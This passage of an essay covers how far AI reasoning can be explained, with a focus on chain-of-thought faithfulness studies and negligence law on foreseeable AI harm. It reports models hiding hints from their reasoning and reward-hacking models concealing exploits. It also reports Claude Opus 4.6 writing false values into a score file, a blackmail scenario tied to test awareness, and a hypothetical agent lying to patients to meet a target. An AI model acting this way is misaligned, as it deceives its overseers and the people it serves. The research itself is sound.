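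The model had combined two facts through an intermediate step, much as a derivation would. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of a state that the question never mentioned. But the step worked through numerical contributions between features, and nothing guaranteed that the result would follow from the facts, as it would in a derivation. One clear two-step inference also does not show that the model reasons this way in general. The same model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

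Anthropic found a similar intermediate step when a model wrote poetry. Although the model produces one token at a time, it prepared the end of a line before starting it. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

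Mathematics provides stronger evidence that language models do more than copy. By 2026 they were producing proofs of results that nobody had proved before. They could not have copied these proofs, although they may have combined familiar methods in new ways, as mathematicians often do.

The term "pattern-matching" therefore fairly describes some failures, such as the subtracted kiwis, but not everything language models do. It is also a poor explanation, because someone who says that the lender's model "matched a pattern" still has to find out which pattern it was and whether it involved the postcode.

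### What a formal check adds

People can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small and well-tested program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The last step of the loan derivation takes one line:

```lean
example (missed refuse : Prop) (rule : missed → refuse) (fact : missed) : refuse := rule fact
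```

Here "missed" and "refuse" stand for two statements. The rule is that "missed" implies "refuse", and the fact is that "missed" is true. Lean accepts the line because applying the rule to the fact yields "refuse". Without the fact, Lean would reject the line.

The check works equally well whether a person, a language model or a random process wrote the line. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts at a proof, most of them wrong, and Lean will reject any that contain an invalid step. A proof that Lean accepts is trustworthy even if the model that wrote it is unreliable and nobody understands how that model works.

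But while a Lean proof explains why a theorem is true, it doesn't show what led the model to the proof's central idea or whether the model will succeed on the next problem. The check also doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what people intended. Lean would accept the line above even if the applicant had paid on time, because the line assumes that the payment was missed.

The same is true of programs that a model writes. Anyone can run a Tower of Hanoi program and check that every move is legal, but the moves do not reveal why the model chose that method. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run programs because they were testing whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. The lender does not need to test this. If a language model wrote a short program that applied the lending policy, the staff could read it, test it and use it for every decision, and how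 the model produced it would matter much less.

### When the model translates and the rules decide

A program made of written rules cannot read a letter, so some developers combine it with a language model. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types of hybrid. In the first, written rules supply information to the language model and monitor it, but the model works out the answer. In the second, the language model translates a person's words into facts, and a rule engine, a program that applies written rules, works out the answer. Only the second type produces a record of the logical steps that caused the decision.

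Chalkidis and colleagues use the second type in a project for Danish public services. They have built a prototype chatbot from an 11-page guideline on what to do after contact with someone who had Covid-19, and are encoding parts of a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. Page 14 of the grants guideline lets the agency ask an applicant for more information by a deadline, which the applicant may ask to extend. If she neither sends the information nor asks for an extension, the agency decides on the information it has, which often means a refusal.

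They encode such passages as a graph of actions connected by rules. Under these rules, the agency can set a deadline only after asking for the information, and once it has asked, it must set one. The system also records which actions people have taken, which are still obligatory and which are currently possible. When a student asks what she has to do next, the language model can translate the question into a form the rule engine can process and put the engine's answer into ordinary language.

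Chalkidis and colleagues write that this ensures the final output is "not a hallucination" (a plausible invention) but a description of a valid proof. That is true only if the translation is correct. Suppose the loan applicant writes that she made the payment due on 3 March "on 4/3". A British reader would take this as 4 March, one day late, and she would qualify under the rules. An American reader would take it as 3 April, 31 days late, and she would not. If the model chose the wrong date, the rule engine would produce a valid derivation of the wrong decision.

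The people who turn a law into formal rules may also misread it or leave out an exception. Some legal terms, such as "reasonable excuse", require case-by-case judgment that no one can fully write down in advance. Even if the engine reaches the right answer, the model may describe it wrongly to the applicant, for example by presenting a possible refusal as certain. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that translating laws into code has always taken immense manual effort, and that purely rule-based systems often fail on ambiguous input or cases nobody anticipated.

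A hybrid system makes some of these errors much easier to find. The lender can show the applicant the sentence "You paid on 3 April" and ask her to confirm it before the rules are applied. The lender cannot make a comparable check when a language model goes directly from the letter to "refuse". Errors in applying vague terms are harder to find, even in a hybrid. If the model classifies an illness as not a "reasonable excuse", it has made part of the decision, and that part is as hard to explain as it would be without the rules.

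How well a system reasons is separate from how well people can explain it. Anyone can explain each decision of the three-rule program, which cannot understand a letter, but nobody can give a complete and readable account of how a model found the proof of a new theorem. If the lender switched to a model that never made a logical mistake, the applicant would have better reason to trust the refusal, but she would still need an investigation to learn whether her postcode had influenced the decision.

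## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can be trusted

The quickest way to investigate the refusal would be to ask the model for its reasons. This would not require access to the weights, and the model would almost certainly give a fluent answer. The value of that answer depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what caused the output.

A model can explain its decision after giving its answer or before. If an applicant asks for an explanation after a refusal, that explanation cannot have caused the refusal. It may still be accurate, because the model processes the application again as it writes. It may also be made up, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be one of the causes of the decision.

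Some of the reasoning a model writes can also have no effect on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites experiments by Boppana and colleagues, who tracked models' internal activity as the models wrote. The models often settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

A model's account of its reasons can be false or incomplete. In the loan example, the postcode had eight times as much effect on the score of "refuse" as the missed payment. If the model wrote that it had refused because of the missed payment, its account would be true but incomplete. If it cited something that had no effect on the score, its account would be false. The incomplete account is hardly better for the applicant, because it leaves out the factor she would most want to challenge.

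### The hint experiment

Researchers who want to check a model's account usually don't know the real cause either. The hint experiment gets around this by planting one:

1. The researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
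3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to D. Nothing else in the question has changed, so the hint almost certainly caused the switch.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, and report the share of cases in which it does.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). In some of their prompts, a supposed expert favoured one answer. In others, the correct options in the worked examples followed a positional pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues.

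Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a further test, models trained to exploit hints for a reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

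Two models are a small sample, so Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions from two tests of academic knowledge. The 41,832 runs correspond to one plain and six hinted versions of each question per model. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

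The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, it was 53.9% for a professor's opinion but 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single figure for how faithful a model is can therefore be misleading, because the same model may acknowledge some influences but not others.

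### What the final answer leaves out

Someone who uses a reasoning model often sees only the final answer. Young searched the chains of thought and the answers separately for keywords such as "professor" and found at least one in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. Young's companion paper examines 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

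| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| In neither text | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest overall rate of acknowledgement, yet in 92.5% of its cases the keywords appeared only in the chain of thought. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, although 93% of its chains of thought did. A lender that passed on only these models' final answers would give applicants almost no chance of learning about such an influence.

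Young suspects that training causes the gap. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, it may learn to keep anything that looks suspicious out of that answer. Length is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. A chain of thought typically runs to thousands of tokens, so a much shorter answer has to omit most of it.

### How the counting method changes the result

How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint depends considerably on the method used to judge its text. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor's hint, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the companion paper, changing the method made a difference of up to 30 points.

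For the professor's hint, the keyword search found a mention in about 97.6% of cases, whereas another language model that judged the full text counted 53.9% as acknowledged. The two can differ because a chain of thought may mention that a professor favours D and then present D as the result of an independent calculation. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Some of the other keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", can easily appear in a long discussion of a chemistry question that never refers to the hint.

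The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (25%) come from different studies, so we can't conclude from them that the first model is more than three times as faithful as the second. Comparisons among Young's 12 models are safer because Young used the same method for all of them.

### When silence is not a lie

All these counts classify a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a chain of thought may only be incomplete. A model's computation is spread over many numbers at once, so any short account in words leaves something out.

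They first reproduced the usual result with three small models of up to 8 billion weights. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the metadata and black squares that marked the suggested answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to these chains.

One test replaced the model's whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. The other test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. It applied only where the model gave the same answer with and without its chain of thought. For one of the three models, at least half of these chains contained a step that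 changed the answer when unlearned.

These tests show that the written reasoning affected the answer, but not that the reasoning was accurate. A model that invents a bad argument for D and then chooses D because of it would pass the three-dots test.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model that omits the hint in one response would mention it in another. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor's hint, this chance came close to 90% at 16 attempts for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance. They infer that many of the responses that left out the professor were incomplete rather than unfaithful, but they do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

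The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint with probability *q* in each attempt, then

$$P(\text{at least one mention in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

If each explanation has only a 13% chance (*q*) of mentioning the decisive factor, the chance that at least one of sixteen (*k*) mentions it is 89%. But the loan applicant gets only one explanation, which at that rate would leave out the factor 87% of the time. Each of fifteen further attempts would also describe a different run of the model. Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain the omissions, because Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out a hint the model had used were longer than those that mentioned it.

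Still, the objection is right about the usual headline claim. A low rate of acknowledgement shows that readers cannot rely on a chain of thought to list every important influence, but it does not show that the stated reasons are false, which would require a different kind of test.

### A real calculation and an invented one

Researchers can use circuit tracing to compare a chain of thought with the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku two similar problems. The first was to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by 5 and round down. The model wrote that the root was 0.8, and its internal activity included features for finding the square root of 64, so the written reasoning was faithful for that step.

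The second problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not easily calculate. The model still wrote down a value as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found no sign that it had. They then added a remark in which the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model now wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer was 3.

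Circuit tracing misses a great deal, so a calculation's absence from a graph is only weak evidence that the model did not perform it. The evidence that the model worked backwards is much stronger, because the researchers could see that calculation in the graph. In the written answer, the steps the model performed and the steps it made up look equally competent. A reader with a calculator can catch a false cosine, but not a false statement such as "the applicant's history suggests an elevated risk".

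### Which internal activity a model can report

In July 2026 Anthropic published research that may help explain why some of these accounts are accurate and others are not. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of internal activity that a model can put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

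Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the list of numbers for the token at position t in layer ℓ, and the other h is the list in the last layer at the same or a later position, t′. The fraction measures how a small change in the first list changes the second, and 𝔼 is the average over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The model has a step that converts the last list into scores for tokens, and combining J with that step gives one pattern for every token in the vocabulary. The pattern for "soccer", for example, is the change in the first list that most strongly raises the score of "soccer" now or later in the text. Because J is an average, the patterns reflect what the model could write in many contexts, not just what it is about to write in one.

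Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part made of these reportable patterns and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

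The model also used these patterns in reasoning that it never wrote down. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" was active while it worked out the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Swaps like this changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 similar questions.

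Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active reportable patterns at every token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before.

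The patterns a model can report never account for more than 10% of the variation in its activity, so most of its processing takes place outside them. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

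In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared among the reportable patterns. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's reply. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

In this experiment, the model used one route to act on a piece of information and another to report it, which is a reason to doubt a model's explanations of its decisions. If a postcode affected the lender's decision by the first route, the model might have nothing accurate to report about it, or might construct a plausible answer only when asked. This is an inference from simpler tasks, because Gurnee and colleagues did not test explanations of decisions about people.

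The reportable patterns can also reveal what a model leaves out of its text. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file that contained the score, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values.

### What the invited commentators disputed

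Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they accept that reportable patterns have a special role but disagree with parts of the interpretation.

The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised systems work in parallel, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a small space that all of them share. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark. They point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate in loops, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. People can hold three or four items in mind, while the study found about 25 patterns active at a time in the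 model. Many of these patterns overlap in meaning, and a later analysis estimated that they represent about six separate ideas.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question whether the patterns form a single workspace. Some might be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little connection between them. The method selects patterns that strongly influence later words, so their wide influence inside the model is partly a result of how the researchers chose them. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so an auditor would learn little from finding no pattern for "postcode discrimination", which is several tokens long.

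Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is convinced that models have a working memory of this kind, and his team repeated some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping patterns changed the model's reports only weakly. The tests with several languages worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to the model being weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the pattern for the final answer worked better than swapping the one for the intermediate step, so these questions gave no clear evidence of a separate intermediate step.

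Nanda also doubts one of Anthropic's results. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda replies that the suppression may only have stopped the model from writing words like "fake", which could have changed what it did next. He expects the method to produce many false alarms and recommends it for finding possible explanations, which investigators would then have to confirm in other ways.

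### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The evaluation organisation METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it fails tests of faithfulness. Young considers his results consistent with this. In his data, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in most cases where the answer did not.

Nanda's commentary gives a reason to expect this on difficult tasks. A model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence while it computes one token. If a task needs more, the model has to write intermediate results into its chain of thought and read them back. The suppression experiment supports his argument. When its reportable patterns were suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once.

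The argument is strongest for complicated plans, which would be hard for a model to carry out without writing anything down. It is much weaker in the loan applicant's case, because a bias against a postcode needs no long calculation and can raise the score of "refuse" without appearing in the text. Nanda also expects the advantage to shrink as larger models become able to do more computation per token.

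### People misreport their reasons too

Human explanations are unreliable too, so the charge of a double standard also arises here. The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left by 12%. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. This closely resembles a hint experiment in which the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation leaves it out. Dehaene and Naccache draw a similar parallel between people who invent reasons for their actions and the model that misdescribed its addition, although they consider the evidence about models incomplete.

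Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, accepts that people lie about their motives and often act before they have worked out why. She argues that their reasons are still easier to infer than a language model's, because people share a biology, many experiences and often a culture, and have a lot of practice at guessing what others really intend. The same skill misleads them with a model, because it is trained to sound human and people tend to believe speakers who do.

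The second half of this reply is stronger than the first. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour with the same common assumptions an observer would use, so a shared background can make a human explanation sound right without making it accurate. Trusting a fluent model is still dangerous, and a lender that printed the model's reasons on its refusal letters would add to the danger.

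A model's account of its reasons is, in one respect, easier to test than a person's. A lender can change one detail of a loan application, such as the postcode, and rerun it in seconds to check whether the factors given in the model's explanation really mattered. The same test does not work on a loan officer, because nobody can return her to the state she was in before she read the original application.

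## Whether opacity makes harm and decisions unforeseeable in law

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer or user for negligence. The defendant will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. This argument sounds convincing if even the developer cannot explain the system's output, but it can fail because courts have often held people liable for accidents whose details nobody could have predicted. Much depends on how precisely a court describes the harm that the defendant should have foreseen.

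### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In the United States, a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. The breach must also be a "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough to the injury for liability to be fair. Abungu explains that US courts consider foreseeability when they decide on duty, breach and proximate cause.

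The judge decides *duty*, which is whether the defendant had to take care towards someone like the claimant. In the best-known case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion led to the injury of Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge Andrews disagreed because he thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, but most American states have kept it.

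*Breach* is usually for the jury, which asks whether the defendant was as careful as a reasonable person would have been. It considers how likely an injury was, how serious it could be and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. The exact injury does not matter at this point. If two friends get equally drunk and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally careless.

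The jury also usually decides *proximate cause*, asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant created. A claim can fail on this element because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

Two British cases show how much can depend on the way a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and a boy was severely burned. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not, and that this was enough. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a worker had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. The heat changed the cover chemically, and shortly afterwards the liquid erupted and burned another man. The Court of Appeal rejected the injured man's claim because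 the eruption was unforeseeable, although a splash could have been foreseen. He might have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid".

### One death under two descriptions

Abungu applies this to a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and he dies before his operation. His family sues the developer.

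Some courts, including those of New York, look closely at the facts of each case when they decide whether a duty exists. In such a court, the developer would argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted the unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the mistake. If the judge accepts this, the developer owed the patient no duty, and the case ends before a jury hears it.

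Another court, considering the same death and the same evidence, could describe the harm as a physical injury caused by the malfunction of an AI agent. Anyone who builds an agent for hospitals can foresee such an injury. The developer would therefore owe a duty, and the jury would consider whether the developer was careful enough.

The narrow description is too specific, because no accident is foreseeable if someone describes it in enough detail. The broad one covers almost anything an agent could do to a person's body, so it is too general. A natural description between the two is that the agent put an urgent patient too far down the list. A hospital would worry about this mistake first if it handed its schedule to any software or to a new clerk, and the developer can foresee it without understanding the model's weights.

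A harder case would be an agent that was given a target for keeping waiting lists short and met it by falsely telling patients that they no longer needed surgery. A judge might call this bizarre, but the developer would have trouble arguing that the general danger was unknown, because developers know that agents sometimes find unintended shortcuts to their goals.

Opacity causes more trouble in the calculation of breach. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that the agent will fatally delay a heart patient, and the court values that loss at $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If a nurse could check every postponed heart operation for $6,000 a year, omitting the check would be careless under Hand's formula. If the check cost $50,000, it would not be. The court can do this sum without knowing how the agent works, but it needs to know the probability. In a hospital with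 5,000 operations a year, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance means one fatal error in 5 million scheduling decisions. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the rate is that low, the developer would need about 15 million realistic tests without a fatal error. The harm is foreseeable, but its probability is very uncertain, so the two sides will argue about how much precaution was reasonable.

### If the developer cannot foresee it, who can?

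*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) takes the most pessimistic position. Negligence law encourages people to take precautions by making them pay for results they should have foreseen. A black-box system may find a pattern no human can perceive, or act at a speed no human can match. Bathaee reasons that if its creator cannot foresee the effects, a reasonable person cannot either. Proximate cause would then become "an arbitrary cutoff for liability", unrelated to how careful anyone had been. He points to financial markets, where much simpler trading programs had already caused sudden crashes that were hard to predict.

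A developer may be unable to predict which solution an agent will choose and still know that some of the possible solutions would hurt people, so the harm can be foreseeable even if the decision is not. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. Nobody knows why it did so. It may have misidentified the baby as rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner without a baby. Its makers had designed it to recognise people and avoid harming them, and it had passed an enormous number of tests without an injury. The Law Commission still thinks it was foreseeable that a robot moving around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby somehow, because under English law even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact way the harm happens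 need not be.

Bathaee's argument is stronger for purely financial losses. The household robot can injure only the people near it, but a trading program can cause losses to people all over the world through the reactions of other programs. The prediction that "someone might lose money" is too vague to guide precautions, and a more specific loss might have been unforeseeable.

Bathaee also considers cases in which the claimant is the one using the opaque system. Suppose a company lies about a research project, and an investment fund's AI buys its shares. To win a claim for fraud, the fund generally has to prove that it relied on the lie. Bathaee writes that this may be impossible if the fund did not save a copy of the system, or if nobody can tell how much weight the system gave to any piece of information. The lack of a saved copy is a real problem, but the fund could have avoided it. Not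 knowing the weight is less serious than he suggests, because an expert with a saved copy could remove the false statement, run the system again and see whether it still buys the shares, just as the lender's engineer removed the postcode from the loan application.

Bathaee rejects two common remedies. He thinks transparency rules would burden new companies and might amount to a ban on systems that nobody can make transparent. He also opposes strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was careful, because people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. He prefers a sliding scale, in which courts can mostly apply the existing tests if a person makes the decision with some help from an AI. If the system acts alone, liability should depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. A jury deciding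 on breach could already consider most of these factors, so his proposal is less radical than his account of the problem.

### A foreseeable kind of harm

The legal scholars Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil reject the idea that opacity defeats negligence law. In Abungu's summary of their views, Herbosch thinks a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen the category of harm, and that the law needs refining but not an overhaul. Weil is more worried about systems that pursue the wrong goals and about malicious users, because judges might disagree on whether such harms were foreseeable. When courts consider proximate cause, he wants them to ask whether someone could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.

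This is close to what the House of Lords did in *Hughes*, and it has the advantage that courts can adopt it without a special theory of AI. But they would still have to decide how broadly to define the kind of harm. The judges in *Doughty* also asked about the kind of harm, and they defined it narrowly.

Abungu agrees with Herbosch and Weil about the direction but wants to change the rules on duty. In states that examine duty in detail, a judge can dismiss a claim before any jury considers it. Kentucky's courts moved away from this approach because judges had dismissed too many cases. Abungu proposes that courts deciding whether a duty exists treat any physical or psychological injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. Misalignment means that a system acts against its developers' intentions. In states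 that presume a duty but let policy reasons override it, he would allow an override only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security, and not because of the social benefits of AI in healthcare.

He justifies this with his view that opacity results from developers' abstraction choices. The heart patient's family could win on the question of duty without this theory, since a scheduling error is foreseeable however the opacity arose. The theory matters more for strange accidents, where someone has to bear an unexpected loss.

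Abungu's proposal leaves a gap at proximate cause, a test he keeps unchanged because he thinks it already treats both sides fairly. Yet he also reports that most state courts consider the specific injury at this stage, and that an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim. The hospital agent's developer could therefore lose its argument about the unusual interaction when the judge decides on duty, then win with the same argument before the jury. Weil's proposal would prevent this, so the two reforms work better together than alone.

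Abungu's reform does not help the loan applicant, because it covers only personal injury and her loss is financial. Negligence law protects people much less against financial loss than against injury. If she has a claim, it will more likely rest on discrimination or consumer law.

### The fear of unlimited liability

If courts accept a general enough description of the harm, every harm becomes foreseeable. The Law Commission expresses this worry when it writes that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". A developer that knows its system will sometimes behave unexpectedly could be responsible for every unexpected outcome.

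Both the Law Commission and Abungu reply that foreseeability alone does not make anyone liable. If the makers of the household robot took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty and owe the baby's parents nothing. Nobody would then compensate the parents, but the law already leaves many losses uncompensated, including those caused by careful humans. Abungu adds that his reform is limited to personal injury by agents that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, and that careful developers would still have a defence. He therefore thinks the reform would do little to discourage useful inventions.

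This is a good answer if juries can recognise reasonable care, but it is weaker if nobody knows which precautions work. A jury that sees an injured child and a company that released a system it could not explain may decide that releasing it was careless, and then the defence has little value. But if every developer uses the same tests, a jury may instead conclude that nobody could have done more.

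Abungu discusses a different objection from the philosopher-lawyers Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, that making people pay for unforeseeable harm will not make them more careful, because they cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu accepts part of this, but replies that victims also need compensation and that the prospect of liability might lead developers to choose more readable models. The second reply is better, because strict liability is a more direct way to compensate victims whether or not anyone was careless than a generous reading of foreseeability.

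### Who was in a position to know

Rane asks who could have foreseen the harm, rather than whether it was foreseeable. She argues that ordinary users cannot predict an AI system's behaviour, because they expect it to act like a person who speaks equally well. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes, which a person running the shop would not do. Developers know that their systems behave strangely, and they can find out more by testing them.

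Her main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Human drivers know that people do this, and a pedestrian would not expect a car to make no allowance for it. Uber could have discovered the problem by testing the car with people who crossed outside crosswalks.

Rane adds that the car might have learned about people who cross in the wrong place but never seen one with red hair. A developer can reasonably test for such pedestrians, but not for every combination of hair, clothing, weather and light. Testing therefore makes only some harms foreseeable, and a court still has to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run. Rane suggests that courts ask whether the tests covered a representative sample of real uses, who supplied the test data, and whether the developer left out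 any embarrassing results.

She proposes that courts should presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a human, and that nobody should use one where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed tests of the system's behaviour, letting independent experts repeat the tests, and reviewing the system again before anyone used it for a new purpose.

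These presumptions address a problem with incentives. A developer that finds in testing that its hospital agent sometimes postpones urgent patients can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable, while a competitor that ran no tests can try to. Negligence law partly remedies this by holding defendants to what they should have known as well as what they knew. But the claimant has to show what proper tests would have revealed, usually without access to the system. Rane's presumptions would make the untested system harder to defend than the tested one.

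The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish long reports, often called system cards, that describe tests of how their systems could go wrong. Rane overstates how little they disclose when she writes that they publish no such tests. Her complaint that outsiders often cannot check the results is more accurate. In court, it is very hard to call a behaviour unforeseeable if the developer has described it in its own system card.

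Rane's claim that users cannot foresee an AI system's mistakes is also too general. She cites *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in Florida, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road. Rane writes that the jury found this unconvincing. The jury did hold Tesla liable in 2025, but it assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to the company. Someone who has received clear warnings, or has seen a system fail before, can foresee some of its failures. A doctor who relies on a chatbot's dosage without checking it is better able to foresee a mistake than a pedestrian who doesn't know that a computer is driving the approaching car.

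That case did not involve a language model. In early 2026, Abungu still described the foreseeability of harm by autonomous agents as a question courts would soon have to answer. He cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

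### What the programmer knew

In negligence, it can be enough that a person should have anticipated a harm. Some other claims and most serious crimes require that the person actually knew or intended something, and opacity is a greater obstacle there.

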